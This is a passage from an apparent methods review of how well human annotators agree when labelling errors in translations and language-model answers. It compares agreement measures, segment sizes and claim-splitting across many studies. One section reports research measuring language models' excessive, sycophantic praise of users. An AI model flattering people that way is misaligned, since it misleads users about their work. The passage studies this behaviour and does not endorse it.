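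In the ESA results, the two groups agreed with each other better than annotators agreed with their own earlier scores (Pearson's correlation 0.48 against 0.40, Kendall's tau 0.25 against 0.15). This is also odd, because people who score inconsistently from one month to the next should normally agree even less with other annotators. Differences of about 0.1 between such correlations are probably too unstable to show which protocol is better.

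The MQM spans show a similar reversal. About 50% of the errors overlapped between the specialists and the official annotators, compared with 29% when specialists repeated their own work. This is because the official annotators had marked so much of the text that a specialist's mark was likely to touch one of theirs. Only 10% of the errors also matched in severity and category.

In October 2026, Almaghout and colleagues published agreement figures for a much wider range of languages. They used MQM labels from WMT 2023 for two language pairs, ESA labels from WMT 2025 for 14 pairs, and their own MQM labels on translated web pages for 70 pairs. Two professionals independently labelled each passage from the web pages. Spans counted as matching if they shared any character. The F1 score, which the running example calls agreement on flags, was 0.51 on the 2023 data, 0.45 on the 2025 data and 0.36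 on the web pages. A typical web-page passage is about 140 words long, so one annotator has many chances to mark something the other did not.

Annotators agreed much more on some types of error than on others. In the 2023 data, F1 was 0.37 for mistranslations and 0.36 for omissions, but only 0.19 for awkward phrasing and 0.18 for grammar. It was zero for register, meaning a tone that is too formal or too casual. These scores count a match only if both annotators chose the same category, so if one labels a clumsy phrase "grammar" and the other labels it "awkward", they count as disagreeing. The least common categories mostly scored lowest, but they also get fewer matches by chance, so their low scores do not prove that the errors are harder to recognise.

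The annotators agreed especially poorly on which passages contained no errors, with an F1 of 0.10 on the 2023 data and 0.18 on the web pages. Almaghout and colleagues suggest that in a nearly perfect translation several paragraphs long, one annotator will often object to a small imperfection that the other accepts. On the 2025 data, where annotators used the simpler ESA protocol, F1 was 0.47.

Agreement also varied greatly by language pair. Krippendorff's alpha for the overall scores was below the common minimum of 0.667 in nearly all pairs. Russian into English and Chinese into English were among the few exceptions in the web pages. For English into Hindi and English into Thai, alpha was close to zero or negative. For both pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores matched one round of human labels far better than the other, so the researchers suspected a problem with one of the rounds.

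The highest alpha, above 0.90, was for English into Egyptian Arabic. Agreement was high because about 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the guidelines told annotators to give any translation in the wrong variety a zero. This alpha therefore does not show how well the same annotators would agree on errors within an Egyptian Arabic text.

It is hard to judge how well a model marks errors without a human comparison. On the 2023 data, the two best models reached F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.44 with the human annotators, slightly below the 0.51 between humans. Thellmann and colleagues report a higher average of 0.55 for GPT-5.2 against human annotators across nine languages, ranging from 0.34 to 0.78, under a stricter matching rule. But they had only one annotator for each language, so their data cannot show whether a second translator would have done better or worse than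 the model.

### Praise, conversations and reasoning

Some segment labels describe a model's manner rather than its mistakes. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studied how often language models flatter their users. Two of the authors labelled 1,909 sentences as praise for the person, the process or the outcome, or as no praise, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62. They also rated the strength of the praise, with a weighted kappa of 0.75. Weighted kappa treats near misses as smaller disagreements than wide ones, so the higher value does not show that strength was easier to judge than type.

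The same two authors then judged whether the praise in 1,000 whole responses was excessive, given who the user was and what they had contributed, and reached a kappa of 0.74. Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested whether outsiders would agree. They recruited two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years of classroom experience, and gave them a definition of praise but no training in the authors' method. The teachers' kappa with each other was 0.58, and their kappa with the authors averaged 0.45.

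The fall from 0.74 to 0.45 matters for any dataset whose authors did the labelling. Two researchers who have worked on a definition together can apply it consistently even if other people understand it differently. Of the three figures, agreement between teachers and authors best indicates whether the labels reflect what other people would call excessive, but many researchers report only agreement between authors.

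Agreement was lower still for conversation turns, which are whole replies rather than sentences. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn. The average kappa was 0.33, and all five gave the same label only about a quarter of the time. Unanimity among five is a demanding test, because even if each annotator independently gave the usual label 76% of the time, all five would do so in only 25% of cases (0.76⁵).

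Models that mark errors were also more reliable on turns where annotators agreed. In binary judgements, a language model matched the most common human label 93% of the time when all five annotators had agreed, and about 76% of the time when only two had. A poor match between a model and a human label may therefore be due to an unreliable human label.

Two annotators may also mark different parts of a text without either being wrong. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) examined spans that language models had marked in two kinds of text, including descriptions generated from data. The spans that the researchers considered correct had a character overlap with the human annotations of 24% on a strict count and 51% on a lenient one. If a text has several faults and each annotator marks only some of them, overlap will be low even when every mark is justified.

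There is less evidence on reasoning. In a check reported in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts labelled the nodes and edges of graphs (the items and the links between them) and agreed on 92.6% of the labels. The researchers also report a prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) of 0.85. With two possible labels, PABAK is twice the raw agreement minus one, the same as Randolph's kappa, so it adds no information beyond the raw agreement.

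The researchers chose PABAK because most of the labels were "correct", which lowers Cohen's kappa. With raw agreement of 92.6%, Cohen's kappa would be 0.59 if 90% of the labels were "correct" and 0.22 if 95% were. At 95%, the experts would rarely have picked out the same mistakes, and a PABAK of 0.85 would not show this. The 84% agreement reported for *PRO-Step* is between human step labels and a model's, so it doesn't show how often two people would agree.

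### Whether better models are harder to label

Better models might be harder to annotate, because their obvious mistakes disappear and subtle ones remain. But Cohen's kappa can also fall simply because errors become rarer. The two annotators described earlier each miss 20% of the bad sentences and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. When 30% of the sentences contain errors, their kappa is 0.67 and their raw agreement is 88%. When 1% contain errors, kappa falls to 0.22 while raw agreement rises to 96%. Someone who followed only kappa would conclude that labelling had become much harder, and raw agreement alone would suggest the opposite, even though the annotators' skill has not changed.

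The ideal test would therefore have the same annotators label the output of several models. *FFE-HALLU*, a Persian benchmark (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), comes close. The researchers gave six models 200 English idioms each and asked for an equivalent Persian idiom. Two native speakers labelled every answer as correct, as a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or as a hallucination, meaning a literal translation or an invented phrase. A third settled their disagreements. The researchers then had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label the same answers, and measured how often each model's labels matched the final human ones.

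| Model that wrote the answers | Correct answers | GPT-4.1 as judge: agreement (kappa) | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge: agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 76% (0.41) | 79% (0.53) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 70% (0.35) | 73% (0.41) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 64% (0.42) | 66% (0.46) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30.5% | 58% (0.32) | 67% (0.46) |
| Gemma3-27B | 15% | 58% (0.26) | 65% (0.32) |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.5% | 59% (0.06) | 73% (0.15) |

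For GPT-4.1 as judge, agreement was highest on the two best models and lowest on the three worst, which does not support the idea that better models are harder to label. The researchers attribute this to the judges' trouble recognising invented idioms, which they often took for real idioms with the wrong meaning. In this task, the weak models made the errors that were hard to classify. Real idioms are in the dictionary, but an invented one can sound authentic, and only someone who knows Persian well can be sure that nobody uses it.

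Gemini's agreement follows a different pattern. It is high for the best model and also fairly high for the worst, Qwen. Because 94% of Qwen's answers were hallucinations, a judge could agree often with the human labels by giving that label most of the time. Kappa corrects for this and drops to 0.15, as Hosseini and colleagues note. Very bad output can lower kappa just as very good output can, because one label dominates in both cases.

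The trend was weaker in a second task, where the models had to produce a Persian idiom from its meaning. As judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 70.5% of its own answers and 69.5% of Qwen's, although people had accepted 60.5% of GPT-4.1's answers and only 7% of Qwen's. Agreement on the other models' answers was between 61.5% and 71.5%.

The table compares language models' labels with human labels, which a third person had sometimes decided, so it doesn't measure disagreement between people. One of the judge models was also scoring its own answers. A judge model with poor Persian could find weak models' answers harder to label even if two native speakers found them easier. The study shows at most that better output does not always make labels harder to reproduce.

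The translation data offer more direct evidence. Almaghout and colleagues argue that as translation systems improve, they differ increasingly in their minor errors. Their human annotators agreed less on minor errors than on major ones in two of the datasets, with an F1 of 0.33 against 0.45 on the 2023 data and 0.23 against 0.32 on the 2025 data. Minor errors were more common, which should have produced more chance matches, so chance is unlikely to explain the lower agreement. On the web pages, however, annotators agreed more on minor errors (0.27) than on major ones (0.20).

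Annotators agreed less on spans in the 2025 data than in the 2023 data (0.45 against 0.51), but they agreed more on which passages were free of errors. Between the two years, the annotators had switched from MQM to ESA, and the number of language pairs had grown from 2 to 14. Either change in agreement could therefore reflect the protocol or the languages instead of the quality of the translations.

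Other recent studies give mixed results. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, agreement among the five annotators was highest on two baselines, one called "random" and the other made of GPT-4 rephrasings, and about the same for all the other models. That would fit a pattern in which the extremes are easy to score and everything in between is about equally hard. *Sycophantic Praise* reports a kappa of 0.74 on responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released in 2026, so annotators can agree well even on text from strong models. But they can recognize praise without looking anything up. When Yan and colleagues asked experts to choose between translations by GPT-4 and a professional translator, which were fairly similar in quality, agreement was not far above chance.

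The evidence is consistent with the narrower claim that annotators agree less when judging small differences in quality, and they may have to make more of these judgements as models improve. It is still unclear whether they also agree less on factual errors in long answers. A convincing test would have the same people label weak and strong models' answers to the same questions, and would report the error rate and all four counts for each model.

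### The figures by measure

The table below groups the results by agreement measure, because numbers from different measures aren't directly comparable. For a two-way choice, raw agreement of 62% is far worse than a kappa of 0.62. Even within a group, results may differ because some texts contain a larger share of errors than others.

| Measure | Task | Annotators and items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
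| **Raw agreement** | Irrelevant material, per sub-sentence (Wu and colleagues) | Two crowdworkers per answer, 300 answers | 83% |
| | Factual error, per sentence (same study) | Same | 92% |
| | Missing information, per answer (same study) | Same | 85% |
| | Better of two translations (Yan and colleagues) | Six experts, 40 pairs | 62% on average |
| | Nodes and edges (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*) | Three domain experts | 92.6% |
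| **Cohen's kappa** | Type of praise, per sentence (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Two authors, 1,909 sentences | 0.62 |
| | Excessive praise, per response (same study) | Two authors, 1,000 responses | 0.74 |
| | Excessive praise, per response (same study) | Two teachers | 0.58 |
| | Conversation turns (*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*) | Five annotators per turn | 0.33 on average |
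| | Translation errors under MQM, per segment (Yan and colleagues) | Experts, eight tasks of 200 source sentences | 0.23 to 0.54 |
| | Same, English–German | WMT 2020 and 2021 labels | 0.21 and 0.23 |
| **Weighted kappa** | Strength of praise (Vennemeyer and colleagues) | Two authors | 0.75 |
| **PABAK** | Nodes and edges (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*) | Three domain experts | 0.85 |
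| **Krippendorff's alpha, spans** | Translation errors under MQM (Yan and colleagues) | Experts, eight tasks of 200 source sentences | 0.44 to 0.88 |
| | Same, English–German | WMT 2020 and 2021 labels | 0.46 and 0.50 |
| **Span F1, any shared character** | Translation errors under MQM, WMT 2023 (Almaghout and colleagues) | Three rounds, 2 language pairs | 0.51 |
| | Translation errors under MQM, web pages (same study) | Two professionals per passage, 70 language pairs | 0.36 |
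| | Translation errors under ESA, WMT 2025 (same study) | 14 language pairs | 0.45 |
| **Pearson's correlation of scores** | ESA, English–German (Kocmi and colleagues) | Groups of 8 and 10, 2,027 passages | 0.48 |
| | MQM, English–German (same study) | Ten specialists against the official labels, same passages | 0.28 |

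## What the size of the segment does to agreement

The figures in the previous section can't show whether people agree more about shorter segments, because the studies also differed in their texts and annotators. Three other studies collected judgements of the same texts both in small segments and as wholes. All three report better agreement on small segments for questions of fact or meaning, but much of that improvement may come from averaging many labels, or from the rarity of errors, rather than from better judgement.

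### Sentences and whole articles in translation

Castilho hired five professional translators to assess Google Translate's Brazilian Portuguese versions of English news articles. She used two sets of 500 sentences, each set taken from 32 articles. The translators scored single sentences in random order in one format, and read whole articles and gave each a single score in the other. They rated how much of the meaning had survived and how fluent the Portuguese was, both from 1 to 4, and marked which of four types of error they found. They also chose between the Google Translate and DeepL versions, with ties allowed.

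The first pair of translators judged one set of texts by sentence and the other by article, and the second pair did the reverse, so no translator judged the same text both ways. The table gives Cohen's kappa for each pair.

| Question | First pair, sentences | First pair, articles | Second pair, sentences | Second pair, articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much meaning survives | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
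| Fluency | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Type of error | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Better of two translations | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

When the same annotators scored different texts, agreement was higher for sentences in seven of eight comparisons, all except fluency. When different annotators scored the same texts, it was higher for sentences in six of eight.

The samples are too small for firm conclusions. With 32 articles, the second pair's raw agreement of 44% on meaning has a 95% interval from about 27% to 61%. One translator in the first pair also admitted to being distracted, so Castilho had a fifth translator repeat that person's work. Across the first pair and the fifth translator, kappa for meaning was only 0.04 on sentences and −0.12 on articles.

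The result is very different when the question is only whether a text contains any error. The first pair agreed on 60% of sentences and 90% of articles, and the second pair on 76% and 100%. Articles averaged about 16 sentences, so if 30% of sentences contain an error and errors fall independently, only about one article in 250 will have none. Two translators can therefore agree on every article without noticing any of the same errors. The second pair found errors in all 32 articles, so their kappa was undefined, as explained earlier.

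Castilho suggests that whole articles were hard to score for meaning because each one mixed good, passable and poor sentences. More than 60% of the article scores were a 3 out of 4. Translators could give the same middling score after noticing quite different faults, or weigh the same faults differently.

### Whole summaries and single clauses

The best-known evidence for scoring small segments comes from *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023). *LONGEVAL* studied whether summaries were faithful, meaning supported by the source text. It used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaging a little over 200 words. Three annotators rated each summary as a whole, on a scale of 1 to 100 for the stories and a short scale for the articles. Three others labelled every clause as supported or unsupported, and the summary's score was the percentage of supported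 clauses.

The three scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 points out of 100 when annotators rated the whole summary and 7.8 when the scores were based on clauses. The standard deviation fell most for the stories, from 18.5 to 6.8. For the articles it fell from 11.8 to 7.3, or from 11.7 to 9.3 when the researchers stopped the summarising models from copying long phrases.

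An average of many labels varies less than a single label, even when the annotators are careless. Suppose a summary has 20 clauses and each annotator gives the wrong label at random 15% of the time. The standard deviation of the summary's score will then be

√(0.15 × 0.85 / 20) = 0.08, or 8 points out of 100

This is almost exactly the reported 7.8. Yet two such annotators would agree on only 0.85² + 0.15² = 75% of the clauses. The spread between scores can therefore be small even when annotators often disagree about which clauses are wrong.

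We can repeat the calculation with the study's own agreement figures. All three annotators gave the same label to 82% of the clauses in the stories and 74% in the articles. Counted in pairs, agreement was 88% and 83%. Krishna and colleagues put a 24-word summary at two or three clauses, which implies 19 to 28 for an average story summary and 17 to 26 for an article summary. If annotators judge each clause independently, the spread should be

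√(share of clauses on which two annotators disagree / (2 × number of clauses))

| | Stories | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of whole ratings | 18.5 | 11.8 and 11.7 |
| Spread of clause-based scores | 6.8 | 7.3 and 9.3 |
| Agreement between two annotators on a clause | 88% | 83% |
| Fleiss' kappa on clauses | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Spread expected from averaging these labels | 4.6 to 5.6 | 5.8 to 7.1 |

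The observed spreads are slightly larger than expected, probably because some annotators were stricter than others throughout a summary. Before averaging, a single clause label in the stories has a spread of about 24 points, more than the 18.5 points for a whole rating on the same scale. Averaging is therefore enough to explain the improvement. The researchers' own test supports this, since keeping only half of the clauses raised the spread by 30% to 40%, compared with the 41% expected from averaging alone.

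The method is still useful for ranking several models, because that requires scores that other raters would reproduce, and averaging makes them reproducible. Reducing the spread for the stories from 18.5 to 6.8 with whole ratings would require averaging about seven independent ones. The clause-based scores also gave much narrower confidence intervals for correlations with automatic metrics, which would not happen if the method had merely squeezed all the scores together. But a developer who trains a model on each label separately gets no benefit from averaging, so the relevant figures for that use are the 88% and 83%.

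Those figures are good, and the rarity of errors does not explain them. The kappas imply that annotators gave the less common label to about 36% of the clauses in the stories and 24% of those in the articles. The study has no comparable figure for whole summaries because nobody gave those a yes/no label.

The annotators who labelled clauses were also screened differently from those who rated whole summaries. They first had to pass a test by recognising planted errors with at least 85% accuracy. Such a test can matter a great deal. In a trial on planted errors, crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time (kappa 0.15), while freelancers with professional writing experience, judging segments of the same size, were right 90% of the time (kappa 0.71).

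### Medical answers and their sentences

Bologna and colleagues avoided comparing different groups by having the same physicians judge the same medical answers both whole and sentence by sentence. For the sentence judgments, they drew six sentences at random from each answer. They measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which ignores how often annotators use each label. For correctness, kappa was 0.74 on whole answers, 0.90 on sentences, and 0.88 when the researchers combined each physician's sentence labels into a verdict on the answer. For relevance, kappa was higher on whole answers (0.71) than on sentences (0.32) or combined verdicts (0.29).

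The researchers chose this coefficient because they believed it "better captures agreement among experts" than Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, and they cite an earlier medical study in support. The choice matters for these data because the physicians considered nearly every sentence correct. Across the three sources of answers, the average correctness score was 0.967 out of 1 for sentences and 0.877 for whole answers.

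Two physicians who each labeled a random 96.7% of sentences correct, without reading them, would agree on 0.967² + 0.033² = 93.6% of the sentences. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one third on a three-point scale, so their kappa would be (0.936 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.90, the same value the real physicians reached.

The calculation is rough because the averages don't show how many ratings were neutral and how many were negative. The table therefore gives a range for random raters, on the assumption that a neutral rating counts as half a point.

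| Quality | Whole answers, reported | Whole answers, random raters | Sentences, reported | Sentences, random raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.44 to 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.81 to 0.90 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.37 to 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.15 to 0.40 |

For correctness, at both ends of the range, the physicians beat the random raters by more on whole answers than on sentences. A handful of disagreements can change this result when nearly every label is the same, so it does not show that whole answers are the better format. But the physicians had few errors to recognise, so the higher kappa for sentences is not evidence that they recognised the same errors more often.

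The fall in agreement on relevance, by contrast, remains after the correction. The physicians agreed more on whole answers than random raters would under any mix of ratings, but their agreement on sentences was within the range expected of random raters. Judging relevance one sentence at a time seems to have removed most of the consistency they had when judging whole answers.

The physicians also rated six answers again at the end of the study. Their second correctness ratings matched the first 97.2% of the time for whole answers and 86.4% for sentences. For relevance, the figures were 86.1% and 63.9%. The researchers warn that six answers are too few to support a conclusion, but these results do not favour sentences either.

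### Turning sentence labels into one verdict

Sentence labels must be combined by some rule to give a verdict on the whole answer, and the choice of rule can change the level of agreement as much as the labels themselves. Bologna and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence in it was wrong. This rule is sensible for medical advice, where one dangerous dose outweighs nine sound sentences, but it also means that a single sentence wrongly flagged as an error makes the whole answer count as incorrect.

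The two annotators from earlier each miss 20% of the bad sentences and wrongly flag 2% of the good ones. On an answer of ten correct sentences, they agree on about 96% of the sentences. But each has an 18% chance of raising at least one false flag (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so they agree on whether the whole answer is correct only 70% of the time. With thirty correct sentences, that agreement drops to 50%, the same as two coin tosses. If an answer contains five bad sentences, however, both annotators will almost certainly flag at least one sentence and so agree that the answer is flawed. The same annotators can therefore look much less reliable on good answers than on poor ones.

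Agreement on whole answers also depends on how the flags are distributed. Suppose again that the 100 sentences A and B checked come from ten answers of ten sentences each. If their 8 separate flags are all in answers that also contain one of their 6 shared flags, the two annotators agree on all ten verdicts. If the 6 shared flags are in two answers and the 8 separate flags are spread over the other eight, they agree on only two verdicts. Raw agreement on sentences is 92% in both cases. A and B also each report an error rate of 10%, so comparing their averages would not reveal the disagreement.

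Bologna and colleagues applied a lenient rule for relevance, counting an answer as relevant if at least one of its sentences was. The kappa of 0.29 on this yes/no verdict means that two physicians agreed on only about 65% of the answers, where one would expect near-unanimity. In many cases, one of them must have found none of the six sentences relevant, although physicians who read the answers whole considered most of the answers relevant. The physicians who rated individual sentences may have expected each one to answer the patient's question by itself.

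Krishna and colleagues used averaging, which limits the effect of any single false flag but treats all clauses as equally important. They acknowledge that some clauses matter more than others, for example in medical summaries, and that a consistent measure of importance would be hard to establish across fields.

### What changes as segments get smaller

One advantage of small segments is that they contain fewer claims. The sentence "Neil Armstrong and Michael Collins walked on the Moon" is half right. One annotator may pass it because Armstrong did, while another flags it because Collins didn't. Guidelines can settle this by requiring a flag for any error, but annotators must still check every claim, and they have more chances to miss an error when a sentence contains more claims. Krishna and colleagues split the sentences in both of their datasets at conjunctions and punctuation because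 the sentences contained so much information.

In *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (Adams, Zucker and Elhadad, 2023), six clinicians checked machine-written summaries of hospital stays. In a pilot, the researchers found that whole sentences were too coarse, while single medical terms were too fine and missed some of the content. They settled on units in between, such as a condition, a drug or "discharged to home", and marked these by hand before the clinicians began. Sentences contained 3.2 units on average, and the clinicians found a mistake in 18% of the units. If mistakes fell independently, yes/no labels on whole sentences would have marked about 47% of them as wrong (1 − 0.82^3.2), even though 82% of the units were sound.

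But annotators lose context as segments shrink. Castilho cites a survey of 300 sentences in which more than a third needed more context to be translated properly. Her own data contain several examples, including a sentence about football in which the software had translated "fired" and "box" without their sporting sense. One translator recognised the subject and said that none of the meaning had survived. Two others gave the translation full marks, and one of them wondered whether "Hazard" was a person's name.

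The two translators who missed the football terms agreed with each other, so a lack of context can raise agreement as well as lower it. Castilho (2021), in *Towards Document-Level Human MT Evaluation*, uses "misevaluation" for wrong scores that result from judging sentences out of context.

*Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project* (Castilho, 2021) was a follow-up experiment that tested the value of context more directly. Eight translators scored 513 sentences from 14 documents, either as isolated sentences in random order or with the full text open. With the full text, they found the translations easier to understand (5.1 against 3.9 on a six-point scale) and errors easier to recognise, but their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was lower in eight of ten comparisons. Kappa for whether a sentence contained any error fell from 0.29 to 0.22 in one set of texts and from 0.27 to 0.15 in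 the other.

These differences are small, and different translators worked in the two formats. One plausible explanation is that context lets annotators see more faults, such as a pronoun with the wrong gender or a term that changes halfway through, and that they don't all notice the same ones. In that case the labels would be more accurate but less consistent. *LONGEVAL* suggests that annotators also need context from the source. Its annotators judged only one highlighted clause at a time, but almost all said they had to read the entire source first.

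Showing annotators the full text may help them agree on scores for whole documents. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level* (2021) compared two interfaces from a yearly translation competition and found that annotators agreed more on document scores when the whole document was on the screen, though they took considerably longer.

Omissions have no location in the text, so they are a problem for segments of any size below the whole answer. Adams and colleagues partly solved this by attaching an omission to a unit that it makes misleading. For instance, one summary said that a patient could walk but left out the walking frame he needed, so clinicians could flag the mention of walking. They marked 3% of the units this way. Annotators still have no unit to flag when a summary never mentions a diagnosis.

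### Disagreement over the split itself

Annotators rarely disagree about where a sentence ends, but before they can score atomic claims, someone must decide how many there are. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) requires an atomic claim to be indivisible and verifiable, to keep the meaning of the original, and to make sense without the surrounding text. These requirements conflict because a claim that makes sense alone has to repeat names, dates and conditions, each of which could be split off as a separate claim.

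Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, ask how many facts the sentence "The dog was brown and very tall" contains. They had two people independently split three German administrative documents into atomic facts. Agreement remained highly variable even after the researchers had revised the guidelines several times. The annotators differed in how finely they divided sentences containing "and" or "if", and in whether they repeated a condition in every fact it applied to. Schmidt and colleagues regard such disagreement as a sign of incomplete guidelines. They may be right, but their revisions had not resolved it, and three documents are little evidence either way.

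Splitting text into claims with software does not produce a standard segment size. According to *Molecular Facts* (2024), one method produces an average of 20.2 claims per biography and another produces 32.9. The same paper notes that a sentence about an athlete who won a medal at the European Championships in 1986 can count as one claim, or as three about the medal, the event and the year. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) compared several methods on a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock. None produced the claim that he had died without a date or place attached, and only one separated "suspenseful" from "thrilling". The examples in a model's prompt seemed to influence the split more than the instructions did.

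How a text is split into claims affects its score even when annotators agree on the facts. If the sentence about the athlete gives the wrong year for her medal, it scores 0% as one claim and 67% as three. The Apollo answer also scored 67%, with four of six claims supported. If an annotator divides its correct lift-off date into a day and a year, five of seven claims are supported and the score rises to 71%, with the same two errors.

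A common solution is to fix the list of claims before anyone labels it. The annotators then judge identical segments, so researchers can calculate an ordinary kappa. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a language model drafted the claims and two annotators corrected them. The corrections took 35.7 seconds per sentence, and agreeing on a final version took another 48.2. Agreement on the labels makes the whole process look more reliable than it is, because another team would have drawn up a different list.

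In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) try to keep the context without making the claim too large. Their example is a sentence giving France's population as 64.5 million in 2026, excluding overseas departments. Their system stores the population as the core claim and attaches the year and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. A wrong year then makes one of the three units wrong, whereas a method that treats the sentence as a single claim would count the whole sentence as wrong.

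Liu and colleagues compared this system with two others, one that splits text more finely and one that keeps whole statements together. All three used language models to check 157 biographies, and their scores correlated with human scores at between 0.86 and 0.91. The new system usually had a slight advantage. The scores of whole biographies therefore depend little on how the text is divided, probably because averaging evens out the differences. The differences remain when labels are used individually. If one annotator flags the core claim and another flags the year, a model trained on single segments will learn from that disagreement.

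### Which qualities suit small segments

Small segments suit claims that are true or false on their own and that annotators can check against a source. The best evidence for this comes from the clause labels in *LONGEVAL*, which had kappas of 0.74 and 0.53 on texts in which errors were common. The study shows that people can agree on clauses, but it does not show that they would have agreed less on a comparable yes/no question about longer segments.

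Annotators agree less on links between segments than on the segments themselves. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, the experts who labelled graphs of reasoning had a prevalence-adjusted kappa of up to 0.976 for individual items and 0.737 to 0.913 for the links between them. The raw agreement on links was about 87% to 96%. Labels on single sentences may also miss errors that arise only when sentences are combined. Bologna and colleagues mention dosages, where two statements could each be acceptable but together mislead the patient.

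Relevance and completeness depend on the question and on the rest of the answer, and the medical study gives good reason to judge each once for the whole text. The evidence on fluency is inconsistent. One of Castilho's pairs of annotators agreed more on articles and the other slightly more on sentences. In her follow-up experiment, the full text lowered agreement on fluency in one set and raised it in the other.

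Neither format produced good agreement on whether an answer warned the patient of risks. Randolph's kappa was 0.24 on whole answers, and 0.43 or 0.27 in the sentence format, depending on how the researchers combined the labels. In either format, physicians must first decide which warnings the answer should have contained. A list of required warnings for each question might help more than any change in segment size, and Bologna and colleagues suggest such checklists for future work.

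## How much of the disagreement is error

Annotators A and B gave different labels to 8 of their 100 sentences. If every sentence has one correct label, one of the two was wrong each time, so at least 8 of their 200 labels (4%) are wrong. The total is higher if both mislabeled any of the other 92 sentences the same way, and lower if the guidelines allow either label for some of the 8.

### Where disagreements come from

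The examples in this table use the Apollo answer or a variation on it.

| Source of disagreement | Example | Is a label wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error | One annotator flags Michael Collins's moonwalk, and the other reads past it. | Yes |
| Different strictness | One flags "five days later" because the gap was four, and the other passes it as close enough. | Yes, if the guidelines say how exact a number must be |
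| Unclear guidelines | The source omits the lift-off date, and the annotators differ on whether it is common knowledge that needs no source. | Not until somebody settles the rule |
| Order of categories | One marks a wrong return date as irrelevant and never checks it, and the other finds it relevant and flags it as false. | The first annotator's factual label is missing rather than wrong |
| Inherited error | An answer puts the landing on 21 July and then says the flight took five days; one annotator flags only the date, and the other flags both statements. | Depends on the guidelines |
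| Difference of judgement | One considers the return date useful context, and the other considers it padding. | No |

The order of error categories can create apparent factual disagreements between annotators who agree on the facts. Wu and colleagues allowed only one error type per marked span and told workers to pick the first that applied from a list: irrelevant, repetitive, inconsistent with the source passages, unverifiable, incoherent. A worker who found a span irrelevant was supposed to ignore any false statement in it. If another worker found the same span relevant and false, only one of them would flag a factual error, even though they disagreed only about relevance. Likewise, when an answer states a falsehood twice, the second occurrence counts as repetition and gets no factual flag.

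The same guidelines did not require workers to check common sense, but the researchers conceded that what counts as common sense can be subjective and told workers to use their best judgement. Two careful people could therefore follow the instructions exactly and still disagree. Workers also differed in strictness. Wu and colleagues noticed that most marks under five words long for irrelevance or repetition either covered very little information or came from especially strict workers, and they deleted all such marks before training. This removed some trivial complaints but may also have removed correct ones.

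Inherited errors matter most in reasoning, where a wrong step can affect every later one. The annotators for *Let's Verify Step by Step* mostly avoided this problem by stopping at the first bad step. A project that labels every step needs a rule for scoring steps that follow correctly from a false premise, or each annotator will invent their own.

### Looking at the same text twice

A second pass by the same person can separate slips from settled opinions. Riley and colleagues had three professional translators independently mark the errors in each document. One of the three then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. Two of them also revised marks from an automatic system. Nobody told the translators whose marks they were revising. The table shows what they did per 100 existing marks, with Chinese–English first and English–German second.

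| Action, per 100 existing marks | Own marks | Another person's marks | Automatic marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81 / 83 | 62 / 67 | 48 / 48 |
| Changed | 8 / 6 | 13 / 12 | 23 / 28 |
| Deleted | 11 / 10 | 25 / 21 | 29 / 25 |
| New marks added | 30 / 41 | 59 / 55 | 174 / 202 |

Translators who revised their own error annotations added three or four marks for every one they deleted. If their revised lists are right, they had first missed 25% of the errors in Chinese–English (30 of 119) and 31% in English–German (41 of 131), while only about a tenth of their original marks were false. Missed errors seem to be more common than false marks, as Riley and colleagues also conclude. But a reviewer looking for faults in a translation can nearly always find one more, so some of the additions may reflect a stricter second reading.

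The translators deleted about twice as many of a colleague's marks as of their own. Some of the extra deletions must come from different standards and others from mistakes that the colleague would not have recognised, but the table doesn't show how many come from each.

Existing marks also influence the person who revises them. The translators in the table could see their earlier marks and kept more than 80% of them. When Kocmi and colleagues had annotators start again from scratch, the overlap was only 29%. The two studies used different texts and people, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people accept many marks they would not have made again.

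Riley and colleagues tested this by adding false error marks, each one or two tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), where none of the three translators had marked anything. Reviewers kept 13% of the false marks in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. The median reviewer kept only 9% and 14%, respectively, but one English–German reviewer kept 79%. A reviewer this careless will appear to confirm most existing marks, whether or not they are correct.

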